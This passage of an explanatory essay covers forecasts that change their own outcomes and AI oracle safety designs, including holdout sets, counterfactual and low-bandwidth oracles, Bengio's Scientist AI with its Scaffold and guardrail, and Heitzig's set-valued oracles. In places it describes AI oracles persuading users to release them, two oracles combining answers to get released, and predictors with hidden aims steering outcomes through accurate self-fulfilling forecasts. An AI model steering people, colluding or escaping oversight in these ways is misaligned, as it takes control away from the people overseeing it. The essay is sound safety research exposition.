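Hospitals face this choice when they update a risk score, because treatment has already lowered the risk of the patients with high scores. One remedy is a "holdout set", a random group of patients who get no score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) works out how large this group should be for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to the women with the highest scores. If the holdout set is too small, the updated score will be inaccurate for everyone, but if it is too large, many women will go without a useful score.

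For a population with about 400,000 pregnancies between updates, the researchers estimated that the best size for the group with hidden scores was 10,271 women, or 2.6%, with a 90% confidence interval of 8,103 to 12,438. A second method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases. They had to use synthetic data for part of the calculation, so the exact figures matter less than the proportion. In the simplest version of their theory, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a hospital system with four times as many patients would need to hide only twice as many scores.

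Scores can also influence the care of patients in a holdout set, because doctors who see scores for most of their patients may learn how the score behaves and apply that knowledge to the others. To avoid this, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that some doctors could treat only patients without scores.

Holdout sets also raise ethical objections. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, note that a doctor who could use an accurate score has a duty to use it, while hiding it mostly benefits other patients. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, so the updated score would be biased. Choosing whole hospitals at random would let each doctor treat all her patients alike, but the quality of care would depend on where people live. Chislett and colleagues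 still think holdout sets are generally necessary, but they doubt that even consent would justify withholding a score when doing so could seriously harm the patient.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a design in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. Users can read every real answer, but there are no real erasures to test the system's model of what happens when nobody reads one.

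### Questions that need an outcome

The automatic system can score an erased answer only if it can observe the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work has a reason to answer well only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is erased.

Scoring the oracle only on unread answers is a serious restriction, because people often consult a forecast to decide whether to do something. Suppose a company builds a factory only if the oracle predicts a profit. When the prediction is hidden, the company builds nothing, and there is no profit to score the prediction against. To train the oracle on such questions, the company would have to commit to building some factories without seeing the forecast. Distant outcomes are also a problem, since a forecast for 2050 can't be scored until then.

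### The wrong world

Even if all these conditions hold, the answer may not be the one the reader needs. Heitzig (2026) argues in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that the oracle's answer assumes nobody learns it, while people who ask a question intend to read the answer. If the outcome depends on what they believe, the answer accurately describes a situation they are not in. Heitzig prefers an oracle that reports a range of values and takes its readers' reactions into account.

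The objection doesn't apply where readers' beliefs don't affect the outcome, and it matters little where they affect it slightly. Sometimes people also want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out to be false, because they hope to prevent what the oracle predicts.

In a medical example from Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, a patient has a 50% risk without treatment and 10% with it, and doctors give more treatment to patients with higher scores. A score that stays correct after doctors act on it might be 30%, which leads to mild treatment and leaves the risk at 30%. Estimating the risk from a holdout set would give 50%, which would prompt stronger treatment.

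Heitzig's objection is much stronger when people act on what they expect others to do. In the street party example, people come only if they expect a crowd. If hardly anyone comes when there is no forecast, the oracle predicts an empty street, people stay at home, and the prediction comes true. A forecast of a crowd would have been just as accurate and more welcome, but the oracle is designed to predict what would happen without a forecast.

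Readers can't easily correct for this themselves. A company might notice that its profits are always 30% higher than the public forecast, and privately expect 7.8 when the oracle forecasts 6. But if it published 7.8, the profit would be about 8.9. This is the regress that troubled Morgenstern.

As a compromise, Hudson and Treutlein suggest showing people a forecast from a simple fixed rule whenever the oracle's answer is hidden. The oracle would then predict a world where people have read some forecast, which is closer to the real world than one where they have read none. Somebody would have to choose the rule, and the oracle must have no control over that choice.

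### Readers still react

The other main objection is that erasure removes the reward for influencing people but not the influence. The operators can at least measure the influence by comparing what happens when people read the answers with what happens when they don't.

Small effects are hard to detect in this way. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) analyses a similar test, in which researchers assign yes-or-no predictions at random and compare the outcomes. If an event happens 50% of the time after one prediction and 60% after the other, the paper's formula calls for about 190 cases for each prediction. If the rates are 50% and 51%, it calls for about 19,200. With those sample sizes, the test would still miss the effect about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly twice as many cases. The formula also assumes that a prediction affects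 everyone alike. If a prediction encouraged some people and discouraged others, the average might not change.

Influence is probably a bigger problem when answers are long. Suppose someone asks a counterfactual oracle to predict the text of tomorrow's most widely shared post. The oracle is not rewarded for persuading anyone, but the best prediction is a persuasive post, because persuasive posts get shared.

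Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers written by its users, such as "yes" and "no". The users leave out any answer that might persuade them to release the oracle. The design can handle questions with no obvious right answer. For example, a funder could ask which research project to support, fund that project and another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did than the random one.

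People always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answers, so it can still raise its score by changing the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the design suits questions where announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. If the oracle had to answer yes or no on whether a bank run would happen, and depositors took "yes" to mean a run was certain, "yes" would score highest.

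The oracle's reward must also depend on only one answer at a time. Suppose the users think any five-bit message is safe but need a ten-bit answer, so they ask two oracles for half each. The halves could combine into a message that gets both oracles released. To prevent this, the users would have to check and score the first half before asking for the second, which is impossible if half an answer can't be checked.

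### A model of one person's choices

A prediction-only human model could forecast each evening whether a phone's owner will go running the next morning. She would read most of its forecasts, but the phone would hide one in ten at random and later check whether she ran. Running suits this design because the phone can observe it whether or not she has read the forecast. A model that infers her wants would be much harder to score, since no sensor records them.

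The independence condition holds, because she cannot react to the content of a forecast she hasn't seen. But she may react to its existence, as Naito and Shirado's participants did, and she might take a blank screen as bad news. The hidden evenings would therefore show how she behaves when she knows the phone has made a forecast, not how she would behave without the app.

One person provides little data, since the phone would hide only about 36 forecasts a year. If she ran on half of those mornings, the estimate of how often she runs without seeing a forecast would have a standard error of about eight percentage points. A model trained on many people could start with a better guess and correct it using the mornings when her forecast was hidden.

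A harder problem is that she remembers the forecasts she has read. Suppose she would normally run on 50% of mornings, but one version of the app makes forecasts so gloomy that she loses heart and runs on only 20%, including the mornings after hidden forecasts. The lowest possible average squared error on those mornings falls from 0.25 to 0.16. As with the recommender, training alone doesn't push the model toward gloomy forecasts, but a developer who compared versions by their error on hidden forecasts would keep the gloomy one.

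Ofer, a commenter on Dai's essay, described an extreme case of such selection, in which a training method leaves a model alone when it succeeds and scrambles it completely when it fails. If this goes on long enough, the surviving model should behave in ways that lead to success on every later question.

The developer could instead test the versions on people who have never read a forecast from any of them. The winner would then be the version that best predicts people who don't use the app.

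## The Scientist AI predictor and the code that decides what it says

A counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that nobody reads, so its users have to give up some answers. Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggest putting that condition into the question instead. Users ask how probable an event would be if the answer were deleted as soon as it appeared, and then they read the answer anyway. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* had already used a similar approach, in which the erasure happens only in an imagined world.

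Bengio and colleagues call their proposed system Scientist AI because they want it to explain the world without pursuing goals. Its world model would propose theories about what causes what and give each a probability. Its inference machine would then combine those theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a more formal version of the design, which deals differently with forecasts that change their own outcomes. The predictor forecasts the effects of publishing each possible answer, and separate code decides which answer people see.

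### One right answer for each question

The world model in the 2025 design weighs a theory by its prior probability and by how well it predicts the data. The prior halves with every extra bit of the theory's length, so adding ten bits of instructions for a hidden agent would cut the prior to about a thousandth of its original value.

Scientist AI is trained on a fixed dataset with a fixed prior, so it could lower its error only by changing its own parameters, whereas a program that learns by trial and error can get more reward by changing its surroundings. The data and the prior also determine a single correct probability for each question, which the system's answers should approach as computing power grows. If several answers were equally correct, a hidden goal could influence which one the system gave without making it less accurate. The system would also keep no memory between questions,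 so it could not carry a plan from one answer to the next.

The exception is a question with an impossible premise. The probability of y given x is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of x. Suppose the system's records show that a government published a forecast on Monday, and someone asks how likely a petrol shortage was on Tuesday given that the government had published nothing. Both probabilities are zero, so the ratio is undefined and training does not constrain the system's answer. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the system reject questions whose premise is impossible or extremely improbable.

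This causes trouble for questions that assume nobody reads the answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor, so a model conditioned on them ignoring it may give more weight to strange explanations. Suppose it gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hostile AI already controls the records and could make them fit any premise. If the premise would otherwise have a 1 in 100 chance of being true, the hostile AI accounts for about 1% of the cases where the premise holds. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, the hostile AI accounts for 91% of them, and the forecast mostly describes what that AI would do.

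The more people rely on a predictor, the less likely it becomes that nobody reads its answer. A rule against improbable premises could then reject the premise meant to make the forecast safe. A random draw, as with erasure, would keep the premise plausible, but the predictor might assign some probability to the draw being rigged. Other AI systems might also guess the hidden answer and publish it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore concludes, much as Hudson and Treutlein did, that users would probably have to ask about a world without powerful AI.

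Even a safe answer to such a question describes a world in which nobody read it. The 2025 paper suggests asking a second copy of the system whether showing the answer would cause harm. That copy has to predict how readers will react, which the first copy's question excluded.

### Treating a forecast as an action

The 2026 design has the predictor make that prediction from the start. It relies on the difference between observing something and making it happen. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand is not. Causality researchers write pushing the needle down as do(needle = low) and call it an intervention. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing a forecast as an intervention.

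Suppose the government wants to know the chance of a petrol shortage next week. If it publishes nothing, the chance is 5%. If it publishes any figure below 40%, a few motorists fill up early and the chance is 10%. If it publishes 40% or more, many motorists fill up and the chance is 80%.

Let Q be the predictor's probability and Q̃ the number that the government publishes. For each possible announcement q, the question is Q(shortage | do(Q̃ = q)). Each question has one correct answer. For an announcement of 20% it is 10%, and for an announcement of 60% it is 80%. The predictor's answers together form its estimate of the reaction function. This is like predicting a patient's outcome under each treatment, with the announcement as the treatment.

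Interventions also help with improbable premises. Learning that the government published nothing changes the predictor's probabilities for the possible reasons, but setting the announcement to nothing does not, because the design requires an intervention to change only the probabilities of later events.

Bengio and colleagues suggest that the predictor could learn how people react to forecasts from small experiments, in which researchers publish forecasts and record the results, and from exercises based on simulated causes and effects. They also assume that the causal laws behind past events will govern similar events in the future. That assumption is reasonable for physics but less certain for reactions to a new kind of forecaster. Naito and Shirado's participants, for instance, made different choices depending on whether they thought a prediction came from an AI or a random device.

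Training may simulate chains of events that include the predictor's own published forecasts. Under the design, no learning signal may pass back through such a forecast to the predictor. This rule works like the stop-gradient that kept a forecaster from learning to move outcomes.

### Consequence-invariant training

Consequence-invariant training extends this rule to everything that shapes the predictor. The training objective, the updates and the choice of checkpoint must not reward or rank a predictor for the effects of its published answers, whether developers observe those effects, predict them or merely want them. This rules out training on users' ratings and choosing the checkpoint that proves most accurate after release. Developers may still train the predictor to forecast consequences, for example that announcing 60% would cause a shortage, but the training must not reward it for causing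 one.

Goals could also enter through the training text. A language model learns to continue what people write, and may learn to imitate their aims as well. The design therefore records most text as something that somebody said. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The system would record that the company said this on a certain date, and would estimate separately whether the product is safe. A model of people trained on such records should be able to describe people's goals without adopting them, although nobody has yet shown this.

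The 2026 paper also states the rule mathematically, as a symmetry. If futures that were equally probable beforehand are swapped while the past stays unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike.

To illustrate the symmetry, Bengio and colleagues describe a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor publishes a chance of an upward move between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance. A predictor with a hidden aim of bringing the number to 10 could therefore publish 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, and every forecast would be accurate.

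A predictor that respects the symmetry can't do this. Swapping up and down gives an equally probable world, so the predictor's forecasts at 5 and −5 must mirror each other. If it publishes 75% at 5, it must publish 25% at −5, which pushes the number away from 10.

But the symmetry does not prevent steering towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Publishing 25% when the number is above zero and 75% when it is below keeps it within one step of zero about 78% of the time. If the predictor always published 50%, the number would be about eight steps from zero on average after 100 steps. Both sets of forecasts are accurate, and both respect the symmetry. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and say it is hard to check from a system's answers whether its training met the requirement.

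### The code that picks the forecast

The predictor estimates the effect of each possible announcement but does not choose one. Ordinary code around it, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, makes the choice. It looks for a number that meets the consistency constraint:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Here y is the event and x is the context of the question. The constraint requires that if the Scaffold publishes q, the predictor's probability for the event is still q. Such a q is a fixed point of the reaction function as the predictor estimates it. In the petrol example, 10% and 80% both meet the constraint.

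When several numbers meet the constraint, as with the bank run, the Scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit. These may include the predictor's own estimates of harm, which would favour 10% in that example. If no number meets the constraint, the Scaffold can publish one that roughly minimises the residual, the gap between the two sides of the equation.

The score with the smallest residual can be a poor choice. In the earlier example, a bank gives a payment plan to customers with a score above 0.5, who then never default, while everyone else does. The residual is smallest at a score of 0.5, where everyone defaults, but at 0.51 it is only 0.01 larger and nobody defaults. A sensible Scaffold would also have to take harm into account, which the paper's rules allow.

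Before releasing a forecast, the Scaffold also applies a guardrail. The designers define a harmful event H, and the predictor estimates how much releasing the forecast would raise the log-odds of H compared with releasing nothing. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). If the increase reaches a threshold α, the Scaffold withholds the forecast.

If H is a petrol shortage, publishing a 10% forecast doubles its probability from 5% to 10%, which adds about 0.75 to the log-odds. Publishing 80% adds about 4.3. The government would publish nothing with α at 0.5, but would publish the honest 10% forecast with α at 1.

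This rule treats silence as the safe option. If customers without a score get no payment plan and default, the guardrail would rate a score of 0.5 as no worse than silence and release it. Bengio and colleagues note that cases where withholding an answer is risky need a separate analysis.

### An open decision about people

Choosing to publish 10% instead of 80% means choosing how motorists will behave. The consistency constraint limits what the Scaffold can do to them. Doctors who notice that a model exaggerates risks will stop trusting it, but motorists who check the government's record will find that its forecasts come true, and may not realise that a different forecast would also have come true.

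Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent even if the predictor is not. They want to put the system's goals in code that people can inspect, instead of leaving them hidden in a neural network's weights. People can then object to a written criterion, as newspaper readers can object to an editor's choice of forecast.

A criterion is harder to write when people want different things. Suppose house prices in a town will rise if the published forecast is for a rise, and stay flat otherwise. Homeowners would prefer the forecast of a rise, and tenants the forecast of flat prices. The code can't apply "Choose the least harmful forecast" until someone decides whose losses count. An audit could confirm that the code followed its criterion, but not that the town would have agreed to the criterion.

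The 2026 paper leaves it to people to define harm. It adds that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

### The safety bound

The Scaffold depends on the predictor's estimates, so a predictor that wrongly judged dangerous outputs to be safe could defeat it. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to limit the probability that training produces such a predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their main theorem says that, at every stage of training,

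P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Suppose we group all the predictors that random initialisation could produce by how well they do on the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in any group. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. Training can shift probability from one group to another, but dangerous predictors never make up more than C_bad × R_shell of any group, so the same limit holds for any mixture of the groups.

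It is hard to show that the two numbers are small, because nobody can calculate either one directly. Researchers could disprove a low estimate of R_shell by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but failing to find any would not prove the estimate right.

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the predictor acts as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

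The paper calls these numbers illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the share is so tiny because the example treats the mistakes as independent. A neural network uses the same weights to answer similar questions, so one misconception, such as that emotional dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of predictors had that misconception, R_shell would be at least 1%. The paper's appendix acknowledges a related problem, that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors hardly affect the training loss.

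The argument for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors. Training could still favour them by accident if they shared some feature that it rewards. That seems much less likely than when developers reward the effects directly, but this is a judgement about training that the theorem assumes.

The safety argument also assumes that nobody chose the data or the prior to bring about a harmful outcome, and that a perfectly trained predictor behind the guardrail would be safe over the whole period of use. Checking each answer separately does not guarantee this. Suppose each of 20 forecasts adds 0.4 to the log-odds of a disaster, just under a threshold of 0.5. If the increases add up, the probability of the disaster rises from 0.1% to about 75%. Bengio and colleagues leave it to later work to divide a total risk limit among individual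 answers.

The coordination argument works for harms such as an AI system escaping human oversight, but not for a petrol shortage, which a single wrong forecast can cause, or a cancer centre withholding treatment because of one score. The theorem still holds for the last two harms, but there is little reason to think that R_shell is small for them.

### What the next training run learns

The theorem covers a single training run on a fixed dataset. Later runs may use a larger dataset that includes what happened after earlier forecasts, recorded like any other observation.

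This is a milder form of the retrained loan model's feedback loop. A Scientist AI predictor could learn how announcements affect outcomes from records of both. It could then find a stable score at once, while the bank needed several rounds of retraining to get close. No training run would reward a predictor for making the next dataset easier to predict.

But, as at the bank, the records become less informative once the Scaffold settles on an answer. If the government publishes 10% every week for a year, the next dataset contains 52 reactions to that number and none to any other. Motorists might have become more nervous, so that a forecast of 15% would cause a rush, but the records wouldn't show it. The government could vary its forecasts to find out, but that would mean experimenting on motorists and publishing numbers it expects to be wrong.

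Developers could also bring back an incentive between runs, as with the recommender, by publishing forecasts from two versions of the system and basing the next run on the more accurate one. The 2026 paper's rule that results from deployment must not influence the selection of future predictors would forbid this. The paper's theorem covers only one run, however, so it doesn't limit the risk if developers break that rule.

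### Misuse, honest mistakes and other predictors

Bengio and colleagues leave misuse out of their safety argument. A predictor that meets their requirements would be an excellent tool for manipulation, because it could estimate how people would react to any announcement. Someone who wanted a petrol shortage could ask about every possible forecast and publish the one predicted to cause the worst shortage. Dezfouli and colleagues needed a second program to find out how to steer their players, and Scientist AI would make that search much easier. Developers can't remove the ability to predict reactions, because the consistency constraint depends on it.

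They would therefore have to control who can question the predictor and what other systems do with its answers. Lu and Bengio place it inside a larger system with limited permissions, independent checks and human approval. If an AI agent proposed a software patch, for example, the predictor would estimate the chances that it would fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The surrounding code would compare those estimates with preset limits before allowing the patch.

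The argument also does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Suppose the predictor predicts that motorists will stay calm until the published forecast of a shortage reaches 40%, when in fact they rush to fill up at 8%. The Scaffold would publish 10% and cause the shortage. The guardrail would not prevent this, because its estimate of harm comes from the same predictor. The paper recommends cautious thresholds and withholding answers when uncertainty is high, but a predictor can be wrong even when its uncertainty is low.

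The guarantee also covers only one predictor. Suppose a motoring association has its own, and motorists believe whichever forecast is higher. If the association publishes 80%, the chance of a shortage is 80% whatever the government says. The government's forecast of 10% no longer meets the consistency constraint, so its careful criterion has no alternatives to choose between. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a further problem with similarly trained predictors. One might treat its own answer as a guide to what the others will say, and favour answers that would come true if they all gave them. Bengio and colleagues leave interactions between predictors to future work.

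### What exists so far

Scientist AI is still mostly a specification. The 2026 paper contains theorems and informal arguments but no experiments. It sets requirements for turning text into records of who said what, but gives no complete method. The plan is to train the predictor from scratch rather than start from an existing language model, though according to the paper, adapting one could provide evidence about the approach.

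Yoshua Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to develop an alternative to the leading companies' AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article from November 2026, describes the system as still under construction. LawZero lists the 2025 paper and a non-technical overview of the design among its research, along with an experiment on existing language models. The experiment, which did not test whether the predictor would work, found that the models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity.

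In July, LawZero (2026) said that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. Nobody appears to have published a test of a trained Scientist AI predictor on people who read its forecasts. The 2026 paper proposes small experiments as training data, and researchers could use these as a first test by keeping some of the results out of training and comparing them with the predictor's answer for each announcement.

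## An oracle that reports a range instead of a number

In the Scientist AI design, somebody has to write the criterion that picks among forecasts that would each come true. Heitzig, who objected that a counterfactual oracle describes the wrong world, wants to remove that choice. He worries that a capable system could use the freedom to pick among self-fulfilling answers to bring about outcomes it favoured. He doesn't mind that answers influence people, since people consult an oracle to be influenced by it.

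In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it affects how much money they put in and how hard everyone works. If the oracle announces a single number p, the chance of success becomes

g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1)

Announcements of 10%, 80% and 90% each come true. As with the bank run, 80% is a tipping point, and repeated correction leads from just below it to 10% and from just above it to 90%. If the oracle refuses to answer, the startup has a 40% chance.

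Whichever number the oracle picks, it decides something about the founder's future that she didn't ask it to decide. Heitzig would have it report a credal set, a set of admissible probabilities. Credal sets usually express imprecise knowledge. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (Caprio, Chau and Muandet, 2025), for example, studies when algorithms that repeatedly update such sets converge. But the founder's oracle could predict exactly how people would react to every answer and still report a set, because several answers would come true if reported.

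### A range that no reader can prove wrong

To say which set the oracle should report, we need to know how people react to sets. In the startup example they react to the middle of the range, but a wide range unsettles them and pulls the outcome towards 40%. If the set C has midpoint m and width w, the chance of success becomes

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4

Requiring only that this chance lie somewhere in C is too weak, because the range from 0% to 100% always passes. So do 10% alone and 90% alone, and the oracle would again have to pick between them. A range can also pass and then fail once people narrow it down. Announcing "25% to 40%" leads to a chance of 25.5%, which is inside the range, but if everyone settles on 25%, the chance falls to 18%, which is outside it.

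Heitzig therefore requires strong self-consistency:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here C′ is any subset of C, including C itself and the empty set, which represents no answer. The right-hand side is the set of chances that result when people adopt some part of the answer and act on it. The equation means that adopting any subset leads to a chance in C, and that every chance in C results from adopting some subset. The 40% baseline results from the empty set, so it belongs to every strongly self-consistent set.

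The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists. A set is unfalsifiable if every reading of it leads to a chance inside it. The range from 0% to 100% is unfalsifiable, so there is at least one. Let M be the set of values that all unfalsifiable sets share. Any reading of M is also a reading of each of those sets, so the resulting chance lies in all of them and therefore in M. This makes M the smallest unfalsifiable set. Every value in M must also result from some reading of M, because dropping the values that don't would leave a smaller unfalsifiable set. So M is strongly self-consistent.

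The argument uses only the fact that a larger set has more subsets, whereas Brouwer's theorem requires people's reactions to change gradually with the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example where they don't. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% then leads to few cases and a lower one leads to many, so no single number is right. A smallest strongly self-consistent set always exists, but if policymakers do nothing without a forecast, the set here contains just 0% and 100%, which gives them no information.

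When announcements don't affect the outcome, the smallest set contains just one number, the ordinary forecast.

### The founder's answer

We can build the smallest set step by step. Refusing to answer gives 40%, so 40% is in the set. Announcing 40% gives 31%, so 31% is in it too. Announcing 31% gives 23%, and announcing "31% or 40%" gives 27%, so both are in it as well. Heitzig continues this way and finds that the set contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus isolated points up to 40%.

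The set includes the pessimistic forecast of 10%, but not 80% or 90%. The baseline lies below the tipping point, so the search moves down and never reaches the optimistic forecasts. Heitzig also proposes an even-handed variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every number that would come true if reported alone. For the startup, this is the range from 10% to 90%.

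| What people hear | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| The smallest set, spanning 10% to 40% | 22% |
| No answer | 40% |
| The even-handed set, 10% to 90% | 41% |
| 90% | 90% |

An oracle that reports the smallest set could work out that its report will leave the startup with a 22% chance. It can't announce 22%, because that would lower the chance to about 17%. The founder would have done better if she had not asked the oracle.

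### From the baseline to an equilibrium

A set with isolated points is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers an oracle that can announce only intervals. He proves that under two conditions, the smallest interval runs from the baseline to the forecast people would reach by asking repeatedly. The first condition is that g is continuous and never falls as p rises. The second, which he calls no overshoot, is that any chance that results from announcing a range would also result from announcing some single number in it.

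For the startup, asking repeatedly gives 40%, 31%, 23%, 17%, 14% and so on, approaching 10%. The sequence never reaches 10%, so Heitzig adds the limit, which makes the interval 10% to 40%. If the oracle reports whole percentages and rounds outwards, the search stops after widening the interval six times.

He says that the example meets neither condition in full, but g is continuous and rises throughout. It violates only the no-overshoot condition. Announcing 98% leads to a chance of 94.5% and announcing 100% leads to 95%, but announcing "98% to 100%" leads to 94.1%, lower than either, because the ambiguity puts people off.

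The gaps in the smallest set come from allowing answers that have gaps, which intervals by definition don't. This explanation comes from Heitzig's own appendix, although he blames the gaps on this overshoot. The overshoot can't be the cause, because it never happens for ranges between 10% and 40%, and the smallest set contains nothing outside those bounds. In the appendix's example, people react only to the highest number they hear, so there is no overshoot, yet the smallest set consists of separate points (40%, 31%, 23% and so on, together with 10%).

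### What somebody still has to choose

Heitzig calls the choice between the smallest set and the even-handed one a real modelling decision, but argues that the oracle has no discretion either way, because a rule fixed in advance determines its answer. That is true of the oracle, but its designers still have discretion, and the startup's chance is 22% under one rule and 41% under the other. It helps that they would choose one rule for all questions, since it is hard to design a rule that favours a particular founder before anyone knows who will ask.

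No single rule for choosing a range suits every question. In the bank example, the chance of a run is 5% if the newspaper prints nothing, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would come true. If depositors' reactions to ranges don't overshoot, the smallest interval is 5% to 10%, which is informative and calming. An even-handed range would have to extend from 5% to at least 90%, and printing it might start a run.

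The designers must also decide whether the oracle may report any set or only intervals. This choice matters less for the founder, because the set and the interval both span 10% to 40%, and in this example people react only to the span.

A small error in estimating the baseline could change the whole answer. If the startup had a 79% chance without an answer, the smallest interval would be 10% to 79%, but if it had an 81% chance, the interval would be 81% to 90%. The baseline also depends on how people interpret a refusal, and it would be lower if investors took silence as a warning.

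Heitzig considers and rejects a range from the baseline to the nearest stable forecast. With a baseline of 60%, that would be 60% to 90%. But announcing 60% leads to a chance of 54%, so if a reader settled on 60%, the actual chance would fall outside the range.

### Reactions to answers that nobody gave

The rule needs f for every candidate answer, but we can observe f only for the answer the oracle gives. Heitzig lists this problem as an open question. In whole percentages, the candidates include 101 single numbers, 5,151 intervals and more than 10^30 sets. Restricting answers to intervals helps by leaving fewer candidates. The no-overshoot condition also helps, because the search then needs only the reactions to single numbers.

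Data from earlier answers may not help much, because a fixed rule always gives the same answer in the same circumstances. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that a bank generally can't learn the effect of its scores when it sets them this way. Removing discretion therefore also removes the variation needed to check the estimates.

The predictor can still influence the answer without picking it. Suppose it wrongly estimates that no announcement between 31% and 40% would push the startup's chance below 31%. The search stops early, the oracle announces "31% to 40%", and the true chance is 27%. Nobody could detect the error from one startup's success or failure. A predictor with a hidden aim could steer the search this way, so the rule still depends on training that doesn't produce such aims.

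### How people read a range

People often reduce a range to a single number. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study by Johnson and Slovic in which people read about a chemical in drinking water. The most likely cancer risk was 1 in a million, but it could be as low as zero or as high as 10 in a million. About half thought the highest number was the correct one.

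Strong self-consistency allows for such readers. If investors hear "10% to 90%" and act on the 90%, the chance becomes 90%, which is inside the range. But then the investors, or whoever persuaded them to look at the top of the range, chose the outcome. Similarly, if depositors hear that the chance of a bank run is 5% to 90% and act on the 90%, they cause the run.

Other research summarised in *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* found that people's motives and worldviews affect which parts of a range they consider likely. Giving a best estimate and a confidence level made readers less likely to see all values as equally probable or the extremes as most probable. The oracle can't use this remedy, because a best estimate is a single number picked from the range.

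People's dislike of ambiguity also makes the no-overshoot condition doubtful. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* reports that people often attribute such uncertainty to the experts' self-interest or incompetence. An investor who would fund a startup with either a 70% or a 75% chance of success might refuse if the oracle reported "70% to 75%". The founder's numbers are invented, so they can't show how common this is.

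### Putting the range into Scientist AI

Heitzig presents his rule as a possible addition to Scientist AI. The predictor would estimate the chance of success after each hypothetical report, including reports that give a range. Ordinary code would then search for the smallest strongly self-consistent set, and this search would replace the written criterion that breaks ties between fixed points. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail already estimates what happens if the Scaffold releases nothing, so the baseline needs no new component.

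It is hard to design a scoring rule that makes a forecaster report a range honestly. This arrangement avoids that problem because the predictor gives a single probability for an event, given a report, and an ordinary proper scoring rule can grade that probability against what happens. The design's ban on learning from the effects of published forecasts would also have to cover the answer that the search settles on.

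The Scaffold would need some changes, because Bengio and colleagues wrote its consistency constraint for a single published number. Their criteria may also favour the forecast with the least predicted harm, whereas Heitzig designed his rule to favour neither success nor failure. Announcing the smallest set would raise the startup's chance of failure from 60% to 78%, which adds about 0.84 to its log-odds. If the designers counted failure as the harm, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer, and the startup would keep its 40% chance of success.

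Heitzig suggests that the guardrail could use ranges too. If the predictor gave a range for the probability of harm, the code could compare the top of that range with a limit and then publish the forecast, withhold it or refer it to somebody else.
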